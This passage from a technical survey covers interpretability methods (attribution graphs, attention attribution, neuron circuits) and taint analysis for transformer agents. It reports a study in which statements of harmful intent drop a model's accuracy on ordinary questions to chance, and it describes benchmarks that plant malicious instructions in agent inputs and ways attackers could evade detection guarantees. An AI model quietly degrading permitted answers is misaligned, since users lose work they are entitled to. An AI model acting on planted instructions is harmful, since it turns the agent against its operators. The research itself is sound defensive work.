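Ameisen and colleagues tested the transcoder by running the 18-layer model with features in place of all its MLPs. The modified model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts. To exclude easy prompts, they used only those where the original model gave the right token with less than 80% confidence. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reached 59% token accuracy in its replication, with an average of 79 active features.

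### Making the effects linear

Because the replacement model's output so often differs from the original's, Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, measure the gap between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate, and add this gap back as a constant, called an error node. They also freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at their values from that run. The corrected model then reproduces every activation and logit exactly. This would be true even with a poor transcoder, so the match isn't evidence that the features work the way the model does.

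As in the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues, freezing the attention weights makes the heads linear. Everything between two features is then linear too, because the features have replaced the MLPs. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ adds up all the linear routes from the vectors that s writes to the direction that t reads, whether they go through attention heads or straight up the residual stream. A backward pass that treats the nonlinear parts as constants gives these weights for all the sources of a target at once. The graph also has nodes for the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs.

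The values on the edges into a feature add up to the feature's input before the threshold. The table shows invented numbers for a feature that raises the score of "Austin".

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" feature | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error node | – | – | −0.3 |

The total is 3.4. If the threshold is 2, the feature is active with a value of 3.4. Without the "Texas" feature, the total would be 1.4, which is below the threshold, so the feature would switch off. Removing "Texas" therefore lowers the feature's value by 3.4, although the edge from "Texas" is only 2.0. The edges divide up the total on this run, but because of thresholds, an intervention can have a larger or smaller effect than an edge suggests.

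Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning step keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, including indirect influence through other nodes. At the usual settings, this leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there.

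### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers labelled the features by looking at texts that activate them. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features. Features for the word "capital" promote a group labelled "say a capital", which raises the scores of capital cities in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both promote "say Austin". The graph therefore contains the two-step route, along with a shortcut that reaches "Austin" without going through Texas.

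These findings describe the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them on the original model. They inhibited each group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made it give answers that weren't capitals. They then ran a prompt about Oakland to find the corresponding "California" features. When they inhibited "Texas" and activated "California" on the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps to places that aren't US states also changed the answer, but needed stronger activation.

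The swap is the best evidence here, because damaging the model would be unlikely to produce the right capital. The changes in other features are harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so changes in features before that layer agree with the graph by construction. Later features can disagree, either because the graph missed another mechanism or because the original model doesn't contain the indirect route. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

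The same method showed that the model prepares some information well before using it. Asked to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break. Suppressing them and activating a "green" feature affected the last word only when the researchers did this at the line break. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined, and the transcoder may have lacked the right features for some of the others.

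Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open library that participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released for finding and testing circuits. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, reports that several groups have re-implemented the attribution-graph method and that the library covers open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

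### Why a head attended to a token

Because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show why heads attended where they did, which is the same gap as in Information Flow Routes. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no effect on the output. They suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend.

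On some prompts, this omission removes nearly everything of interest. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" directly to the output. The model evidently copied the name, but the graph doesn't show why it chose "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad".

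To find the reason, Kamath and colleagues divide up the attention score, as ACC++ does, but into contributions from pairs of learned features instead of channels. They train SAEs on the residual stream, which express the state at the query position as a sum of feature vectors uᵢ with activations aᵢ, and the state at the key position as a sum of vectors vⱼ with activations bⱼ. With W combining the head's query and key matrices, the score becomes

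score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Each term corresponds to one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that increased the head's attention to a position and those that decreased it.

They also need to know which heads carried each edge. Between features many layers apart, the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that an edge spans a single layer and can pass through only one head at a time. The contribution of head h to an edge is then

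aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ Oₕ Vₕ vₛ) × attentionₕ

where Vₕ and Oₕ are the head's value and output matrices, vₛ and vₜ are the vectors of the two features, and attentionₕ is the attention weight between their positions. The price is that these graphs go through the real MLPs instead of transcoders, so effects through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied the name had queries that matched both names in general and names of aunts or uncles. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle by copying "Aunt" forward to it. Their queries responded to a first name and their keys to a title before a name. This resembles the induction mechanism that earlier researchers found with patching, but here what each head matches is labeled.

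Kamath and colleagues then removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature only from the keys of the copying heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead produced generic names for aunts. This required changing between 3% and 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, fewer than half as many changes were enough, probably because other heads otherwise compensate by starting to attend to the name.

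A high score for one position doesn't fully explain its attention weight, because softmax makes each weight depend on the scores of all positions. A head may attend to "Sally" because "Sally" matched well or because everything else matched badly. The method gives scores for every position, but researchers still have to look through them by hand to find the important negative ones.

### How a harmful request changes an answer

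Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses this method to study a behaviour in which attention matters more than copying. The researchers wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they began each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. This is about what guessing would give, so the model wasn't reliably picking the wrong answer either.

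The harmful statement interfered with the attention step. It usually didn't change which answer the model represented as correct, since a feature that normally marks correct answers was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. Nor did the heads fetch the right letter only for a later component to reverse it, because the heads often didn't attend more to the correct option.

Normally, a feature for "this question needs an answer" in the query matches the "correct answer" feature in the key, and the heads copy the letter of that option. This match remained after a harmful statement, but the interaction between a "refuse and redirect" feature in the query and "harm detection" features in the key lowered the attention score. In one of these heads, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost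 no interaction with the "correct answer" feature.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the normal match adds 3 to the score of the correct option, and the wrong option has a score of 0. If the head attends only to these two positions, softmax gives the correct one 95% of the attention. If the harm-related pair then subtracts 3.2, the correct option's score drops to −0.2 and its share to 45%. The harmful statement has changed the answer without the head copying any of its content, which makes this an implicit flow.

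Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads gave the same result, which is stronger evidence for this route because the feature's other effects stayed in place. The evidence on the key side was less clear. Suppressing the "harm detection" feature on the correct option didn't consistently help, though strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Harm may be represented by many features across many layers, and unexplained error terms also interact with the refusal feature. The base model, before the later training that turns it into an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements. Anthropic asks readers to treat the study like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

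### Features or neurons?

All these graphs depend on learned features, which must be trained for each model and leave errors that nobody can interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers gave up on neurons too early, partly because earlier work made a poor comparison between features and the individual numbers in an MLP's output vector. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons themselves, before the second matrix mixes them. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages meaningful quantities to line up with single neurons during training, whereas nothing similar favors the individual numbers in the output vector.

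They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked units by estimated effect on 300 sentence pairs, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced the rest with their average values. On 40 new pairs, circuits of neuron activations needed about a hundredth as many units as circuits built from the output vector. SAE features still did somewhat better when the ranking came from integrated gradients.

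That difference disappeared when Arora and colleagues ranked the units with RelP, which takes a single backward pass through a linearised copy of the model. About 200 neurons, in a model with more than 450,000 at each token position, then reproduced the preference almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it. They also repeated the Dallas study in the instruction-tuned version of this model, where they found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state and could change the answer by steering them. RelP also freezes attention weights, so switching from features to neurons doesn't fill the gap left by frozen attention.

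A circuit of 200 neurons can choose between two forms of a verb, but it can't do everything else the model does at that position. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons matter for predicting ordinary text. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the selected experts on every forward pass. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

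Tigges and colleagues also traced what activates each neuron and how its output affects later neurons. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had several important ones. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Given the description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though this was an easy test because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, activations simulated from the description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The simulation worked for strong activations, which also accounted for most of the neurons' effect.

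The 92.2% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how it changes with model size by allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and counting the neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. The model that Goodfire used has one expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues had left intact. Counting its neurons raises the share kept under their rule from about 8% to about 18%.

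By comparison, the cross-layer transcoder uses about a hundred features per token, but with that few it matched the 18-layer model's prediction only half the time. Part of the disagreement is over whether to accept many exact units or a few approximate ones. Neurons look sparse enough to trace a narrow behaviour, but a complete account of even one ordinary prediction in a large model would still contain far too many neurons for anyone to read.

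A neuron that activates for unrelated inputs can still add a single concept to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the Gospel of John. These inputs have little else in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

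Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested chosen neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Some researchers now doubt that superposition explains mixed neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata re-examines InceptionV1, an image model that supplied much of the early evidence. He attributes its confusing late layers mostly to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. He reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture make 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. An image model is only indirect evidence about language models, and he presents the general claim as a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the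 Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's findings would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, since unusual behaviour is a main reason for studying models.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to compress is much greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If she is right, the neurons could be perfectly interpretable even though the connections between them are not.

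### Connections that do nothing useful

An attribution graph describes one prompt. Reading the connections directly from the model's weights would be more useful, since the weights are the same for every prompt. Multiplying the relevant matrices gives a virtual weight between any two units, which measures how strongly the first unit's output affects the second. But all units read from and write to the same residual stream. A stream with 256 dimensions can hold at most 256 mutually perpendicular directions, so if 4,096 features share it, many of them must overlap. These overlaps create connections between unrelated units.

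Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study these unwanted connections and write that avoiding them was their main reason for using attribution graphs. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, August 2026), Nicholas Turner and two colleagues at Anthropic reported finding such connections in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and calculated the roughly 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs.

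In one example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct weight from "IN" goes to the output "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Other paths through the model suppress "utions", so the weight does little harm.

To separate such weights from useful ones, Turner and colleagues measured two things. A weight's helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it, which is negative for a harmful weight. This is accurate but takes a lot of computing. Effectiveness is a cheaper estimate of how far the weight changes the model's predictions in either direction:

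effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a)

Here a is the list of amounts the weight adds to each output's logit, and the variance is computed with the model's own probabilities p. In a given context, a weight that adds 5 to a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.0000125, while a weight that adds 2 to a token with a probability of 20% scores 0.32. A large weight can have almost no effect if it promotes a token the model would almost never predict there. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN", while the weight to "E" ranked second.

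Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The most effective weights were all helpful, but the two kinds were mixed in the middle of the range. Large weights can also cancel. One feature fires on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive direct weights come from token positions. Position also reaches the feature through attention with nearly the opposite effect, and the two effects add up to a roughly constant amount. Reading only the direct weights would therefore wrongly suggest that the feature tracks its position in the text.

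Attribution graphs avoid part of this problem because they multiply each weight by the source's activation, so a connection from an inactive feature disappears. They can't remove interference between features that are both active. When "IN" is in the prompt, it raises the score of "utions", and an accurate trace to that output would include the edge. A strong edge can therefore be a real flow of information that serves no purpose.

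Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the model's loss at the end of training was about 3.33). Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats but still left about 50 million weights, many times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average, so a better filter wouldn't make the remaining network much smaller. Turner and colleagues suspect that a readable description of the weights will need a different set of units, because the same computation can look dense in one set and sparse in another.

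## What can taint and dataflow analysis prove about a transformer?

Many practical questions about a model can be answered without a full account of its neurons and weights, which may be too dense to read. Suppose an AI agent reads incoming emails and later runs a shell command. Its operators mainly need to know whether text from an untrusted email reached that command. Program analysts answer such questions about ordinary software with slicing and taint tracking, and several groups have adapted these techniques to neural networks.

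### Slicing a neural network

*Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents NNSlicer, a slicer for image-recognition networks. A slice of ordinary code keeps only the lines that can affect a result. In a neural network, almost every neuron affects every output a little, so an exact slice would be nearly the whole network. NNSlicer therefore keeps only the neurons and connections that contribute most.

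The user chooses some inputs and some output neurons. NNSlicer first runs the network on its whole training set and records each neuron's average activation. It then runs the chosen inputs and notes how far each neuron departs from its average. Finally, it works backwards from the chosen outputs. Each input i of a neuron n receives a contribution of

C × Δy × wᵢ Δxᵢ

where C is the contribution that n itself has received, Δy is how far n is from its average, wᵢ is the weight of the connection, and Δxᵢ is how far the input is from its own average.

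For example, suppose C is 1 and n has two inputs. One is 3 above its average and has a weight of 0.5, and the other is 1 above its average and has a weight of −1. Then n is 0.5 above its own average, and the two contributions are 0.75 and −0.5. NNSlicer keeps only the signs, because the sizes aren't comparable between different kinds of operation. It also drops inputs that barely change n's value, using a threshold that the user sets. A neuron's final score is the sum of its +1s and −1s, and the slice contains everything with a nonzero score.

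Zhang and colleagues tried three uses for these slices. The first was to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the network. They trained a decision tree to predict an image's label from its slice, and flagged the image when the tree and the network disagreed. Across 17 kinds of attack, this caught every altered image, with an average precision of 83%. They tested each altered image alongside its original, so the detector must also have flagged about one in five normal images. The second use was to shrink a network that needs to recognise only a few classes. They removed 55% of the weights without retraining, and accuracy stayed around 80%. The third was to protect a network from theft. When they hid the half of the weights that mattered most for certain classes, an attacker who retrained the rest on 50,000 images reached less than 10% accuracy on those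 classes.

The slices therefore pick out important parts of a network, but they lack the noninterference guarantee that Crichton proves for programs, because the parts left out can still affect the result. NNSlicer also has rules only for the operations in convolutional networks, such as weighted sums and maxima, and none for attention. It took about nine minutes to slice an 11-million-parameter network for one image.

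### Why taint tracking marks everything

If taint rules propagate every mark through a transformer, each output token is marked with every token before it. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues call this taint explosion in *GIF* (2026).

Security tools for AI agents often treat a model's response as if everything in its input could have influenced it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system in which a response takes on the labels of every message and tool description in the model's input. The paper calls this rule sound but possibly too conservative. Once an agent has read one untrusted web page, everything it writes with that page in its context counts as untrusted. As a more permissive alternative, the paper mentions identifying which messages influenced the response and generating a new response from those alone. The dropped messages can't affect the new response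 directly, though they might still affect the choice of what to drop.

*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary programs that insert values, such as a user's question, into a prompt and then use the language model's answer. Assuming that every mark passes from the prompt to the answer gave an F1 score, which combines missed flows and false alarms, of 47.5%. Using language models to judge from each prompt and answer which values had reached the answer raised the score to 81.7%. In files where some inserted values did not reach the answer, these judgements also removed an average of 23% of the lines from backward slices.

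Taint rules also mark too much in ordinary code. She, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Neutaint*, give this example:

```
s := a + b
t := s - b
```

The rules correctly mark `s` with `b`, but they also mark `t` with `b`, which is wrong because `b` has cancelled out. The derivative of `t` with respect to `b` is correctly zero. *Neutaint* therefore trained a small neural network to imitate a program and used the network's gradients to measure how strongly each input affects each result. This imitation is unnecessary for a transformer, which can be differentiated directly, and cancellation is common in a transformer's residual stream. *GIF*, which shares an author with *Neutaint* (Suman Jana), applies a similar idea to language models.

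### Flow as the effect of a small disturbance

In Geometric Information Flow (GIF), Štorek and colleagues imagine adding random noise δ to the embeddings of one span of the prompt and leaving the rest unchanged. If the noise changes the model's probabilities for the next token Y, seeing that token reveals something about the noise. They define the flow from the span as the mutual information I(δ; Y), which is zero if the noise never changes the probabilities.

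Computing this exactly would mean averaging the model's predictions over all possible noise. For very small noise, however, the network is almost linear. The Jacobian J turns a change in the span's embeddings into a change in the final hidden state, and the unembedding U turns that into a change in the logits. The Fisher information matrix F then measures how much a change in the logits alters the probabilities p. Together they give

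M = Jᵀ Uᵀ F U J, where F = diag(p) − p pᵀ

For a particular disturbance δ, the new prediction differs from the original by a KL divergence of about ½ δᵀMδ. The score that GIF assigns to the span is

capacity = ½ log det(I + τM)

where τ is the variance of the noise. For example, if τ is 0.01 and M has one eigenvalue of 300 and otherwise zeros, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 3), or 1 bit.

Their main theorem is that

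I(δ; Y) ≤ capacity + o(τ)

where o(τ) stands for an error that shrinks faster than τ. To prove it, they first measure how far each disturbed prediction is from the original prediction, instead of from the average disturbed prediction. This can only make the result larger. They then replace the divergence with ½ δᵀMδ, whose average is ½ τ times the trace of M (the sum of its diagonal entries). For small τ, this agrees with the capacity. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

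They call this property local soundness. The theorem describes what happens as the noise shrinks towards zero, but doesn't limit the error for noise of any fixed size. It also doesn't cover replacing one word with another, which usually moves an embedding much further. Because M is too large to compute for a big model, the software estimates its trace from random vectors. By their formula, guaranteeing an estimate within 10% with 95% probability takes 181 products with M for each score. Estimates that take much less computation are good enough for ranking, since even the crudest one they tried had a rank correlation of 0.957 with the exact scores.

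Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on three sets of agent tasks. AgentDojo and MSB plant malicious instructions in an agent's inputs, and AgentDAM checks whether an agent leaks private data. For each action, the researchers took the k input tokens with the highest scores and computed what share came from the planted instructions or private data. This share should be higher on runs where the agent carried out the attack or leaked the data. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen run of this kind has a higher share than a randomly chosen harmless run (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance), averaged over six models.

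| Benchmark and k | GIF | Gradient of the chosen token's logit | RTBAS (attention-based) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, k = 5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| AgentDojo, k = 50 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| MSB, k = 5 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| MSB, k = 50 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM, k = 5 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| AgentDAM, k = 50 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

GIF easily beats the attention-based method. But a plain gradient does nearly as well as GIF, so the Fisher matrix, which connects the score to mutual information, contributes little to these results.

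A large flow isn't necessarily harmful, so in practice a language model makes the final judgment. Giving Qwen3-8B only the spans that GIF scored highest, instead of the whole run, raised its F1 score as a judge by 9 to 12%. With one span per action, the judges used 27 to 37% as many tokens on AgentDojo and MSB.

In one example, an agent turned private notes into a public comment that named a neighbour but left out the user's home address. GIF gave the address zero flow, while attention in the last layer gave it 9%. The theorem implies only that tiny disturbances to the address would have almost no effect on the output. A different address might still have changed the output, so the theorem is weaker than the certification of zero flow that Štorek and colleagues describe.

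### Every small effect passes through attention

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, start from the attention weights instead. Since only attention moves information between positions, they ask how a small change at position s can affect what a head writes at a later position t. Their answer is

∂oₜ/∂xₛ = aₜₛ W_O [W_V + (vₛ − ōₜ) qₜᵀ W_K / √d]

Here oₜ is the head's output, xₛ is the normalised vector at s, and aₜₛ is the attention weight. The head's value, key and output matrices are W_V, W_K and W_O. The value at s is vₛ, the weighted average of all the values the head reads is ōₜ, and the query is qₜ, which has length d.

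The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing what the head copies. The second is the effect of changing where it attends, because xₛ also determines the key at s. This second effect is also proportional to aₜₛ. If the score of position s rises by a small amount r, softmax raises its weight by aₜₛ(1 − aₜₛ)r and lowers the other weights by the same total, in proportion to their size. The average value therefore moves by aₜₛ(vₛ − ōₜ)r, which is tiny whenever aₜₛ is tiny.

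This lemma partly settles whether a taint policy should pass marks through keys as well as values. For small changes, a single attention weight limits both. Xu and colleagues then extend the result to the whole network. They give each position a taint level θ, which starts at 1 in the span of interest and at 0 elsewhere. In each layer, the level at position j becomes

Λⱼ θⱼ + ρⱼ Σ aⱼᵢ cⱼᵢ θᵢ, over all heads and all earlier positions i

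The factors Λ, ρ and c bound how much the layer can amplify a disturbance. Λ covers the disturbance already present at position j, including its effect on the queries there. If a head gives a fully tainted position a weight of 0.01, with c = 5 and ρ = 2, that connection adds 0.1 to the taint level at j. Like attention rollout, the calculation multiplies weights along paths and adds up the results, but the amplification factors make the total an upper bound on how strongly the span can affect each position, at least for very small changes.

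The bound is exactly zero if no chain of attention leads from the span to a position. This happens only where the model blocks attention, which the arrows of the graph already showed. The numerical bound is new, but it may be very loose in a deep network. If every layer could double a disturbance, 36 layers would allow it to grow by a factor of nearly 70 billion.

Lean has checked this theorem and the paper's other twelve results. They apply to any stack of standard transformer layers with smooth components, whatever the weights, so they can't describe what a particular trained model does.

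### A tiny attention weight on a decisive input

The same paper contains a counterexample to a tempting shortcut, which is to ignore any input that receives almost no attention. A head chooses between an input and a "sink" position that it attends to by default. The score of the sink is 0. The score of the input is 20u, where u is a number that the input itself determines. The weight on the input is therefore

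1 / (1 + e⁻²⁰ᵘ)

The values at the input and the sink favour different answers, shown in the table with the invented labels "approve" and "deny".

| u | Weight on the input | Weight on the sink | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the recorded run) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | almost 1 | deny |
| 1 | almost 1 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | approve |

On the recorded run, the head gives the input about two billionths of its attention, yet changing u from −1 to 1 flips the answer. The bound still holds because it concerns only very small changes. Near u = −1, the attention weight changes by just 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ per unit of u, and it changes rapidly only around u = 0.

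Xu and colleagues compare this to an implicit flow through a branch that the program doesn't take. Suppose `c` starts at 0 and the program sets it to 1 only if `a` is positive. When `a` is negative, no assignment runs that a taint tracker could mark, yet `c` still depends on `a`. Analysts of ordinary programs can detect this dependence because the code shows both branches. For example, *SPA* (2026), which verifies the plans of AI agents, gives every step inside a conditional or loop the label of the data that controls it. A recorded forward pass, however, shows only the attention pattern that occurred. To find an alternative pattern, someone has to run the model with a different input, as in activation patching.

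The counterexample is an artificial head, and nothing so extreme appeared in real data. Each of 11,746 inputs that reached the output of Qwen3-8B received at least 1% of the attention from at least 11 of the model's 1,152 heads.

An input can also receive heavy attention without affecting the result. Suppose head A gives 0.6 of its attention to input P and 0.4 to input Q, while head C attends only to P and writes −0.6 times what A's matrices would produce from P. The two contributions from P cancel, so only Q affects the result, even though both heads attend more to P than to Q. Any rule that treats more attention as stronger evidence of flow will therefore get this case wrong.

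### Learning which attention counts

Xu and colleagues' tool, also called Sightline, therefore learns from examples. Like the earlier study of programs that call language models, it is designed to identify which values inserted into a prompt reached the output. A value counts as reaching the output if the output visibly copies or transforms it, or if the value determined something about the output, such as a decision or a format. By this standard, 12 to 14% of the values had no effect.

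For each inserted value and each head, Sightline records how much attention the value receives from the positions that produce the output, measured as the average, the maximum, and the value's share of the head's attention to the prompt. In Qwen3-8B this gives 3,456 numbers per value, which a logistic regression combines into one score. The regression can give a head a negative weight, as the cancellation example requires. Forcing it to treat all attention as evidence for a flow lowered its AUROC from 0.965 to about 0.92. Sightline ignores information that travels through a third position on its way to the output. On Qwen3-8B, the direct route accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing a value, and adding two-step routes didn't improve accuracy.

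The test set came from 2,103 families of open-source repositories (a family is a repository and its forks), none of which had supplied training examples. Four models (Qwen3-8B, Granite 4.2 3B, Gemma 4 E2B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B) answered the prompts, giving 4,918 pairs of a value and an output per model. The researchers couldn't run thousands of programs with real users, so a language model proposed values based on the surrounding code. Three of the researchers judged 95 of a sample of 100 values to be plausible.

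Language models also supplied the ground-truth labels. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 read each prompt and output, then saw each other's reasons over up to three rounds. The majority view became the label. Their agreement before discussion was 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels came from reading the text without intervening on the model, so they reflect what a careful reader can see there.

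As a check that doesn't depend on labels, the researchers planted unique names, numbers and web addresses in other prompts. If an output repeats one of these, it must have come from the prompt. This happened 476 times, and Sightline reported every case. A method that reported every value would also pass, so this check only tests for missed flows.

### Limiting the number of missed flows

Neither attention nor gradients can prove that an input had no effect, so Xu and colleagues use conformal prediction to limit the miss rate statistically. Suppose they have labelled examples from 1,000 repository families. They draw one true flow from each family and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If a new family resembles the others, the chance that a true flow drawn from it scores below the threshold is at most 10/1,001, or just under 1%.

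This guarantee holds however poor the score is. But if a method often gives true flows low scores, the threshold has to be very low, and the method excludes few of the inputs that had no effect. The guarantee is also an average over families, so it doesn't cover any particular call. An attacker who designs inputs to escape detection would break the assumption that new cases resemble the old ones.

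The next table compares Sightline with other methods on four measures, with ranges covering the four models. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for values that reached the output and values that didn't. A method that reports every value as reaching the output scores about 47. The next two columns give AUROC as a percentage, first on prompts that repeat a value and then on the 20% of outputs where the model was most confident. The last column gives the percentage of false alarms each method removes when calibrated to miss 1% of true flows.

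| Method | Macro-F1 | Repeated values | Confident outputs | False alarms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 81.1–86.7 | 99.0–100.0 | 90.9–96.0 | 43.9–65.6 |
| Replacing the value | 78.7–80.5 | 88.3–91.8 | 87.3–90.1 | 15.0–22.2 |
| Removing the value | 75.2–78.8 | 54.0–68.8 | 84.2–88.9 | 13.2–18.9 |
| AT2 (attention, fitted to removal effects) | 71.3–75.9 | 88.2–99.6 | 87.9–89.4 | 1.1–37.7 |
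| GIF, first 32 output tokens | 59.6–67.8 | 62.6–73.7 | 62.5–75.3 | 0.6–12.1 |
| GIF, next token only | 47.0–61.3 | 41.7–56.7 | 49.2–65.0 | 0.6–3.6 |

Sightline was trained on the same kind of labels as those in the test, which gave it an advantage. The researchers therefore gave seven competing methods the same labels, along with the text lengths and the number of inserted values. All seven still scored at least 3.2 points lower. When the researchers calibrated Sightline on a different collection of programs, it removed 43.8 to 60.1% of the false alarms.

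To test repeated values, the researchers added two more copies of a value to the prompt, along with an unrelated passage. They kept only the prompts where the value appeared in the output both with and without the extra copies, then checked whether each method scored the original copy above the unrelated passage. Removing one copy usually changes little because the model can use another, as in the OR case from activation patching. Removal correctly shows whether that copy was necessary, but a taint tracker must detect whether the output contains the copy's content, such as a password, even when the prompt repeats it.

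Replacing a value can also miss a flow if the replacement produces the same output. Xu and colleagues found 84 true flows, all among the most confident outputs of Qwen3-8B, where one replacement left the output unchanged but another changed it. Sightline detected 79.8% of these flows, while removing the value detected 46.4%.

### Why GIF does well in one evaluation and badly in the other

GIF's scores shrink as the model becomes more certain. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model gives the chosen one probability p. The Fisher matrix then multiplies the squared effect on the logit difference by p(1 − p). In an invented example, two prompts each contain an important span with a squared effect of 4 and an unimportant span with a squared effect of 1.

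| Prompt | p | Score of the important span | Score of the unimportant span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain answer | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Confident answer | 0.999 | 0.0040 | 0.0010 |

GIF ranks the spans correctly within each prompt. But the important span in the confident case scores far below the unimportant span in the uncertain case, so no single threshold can separate important spans from unimportant ones.

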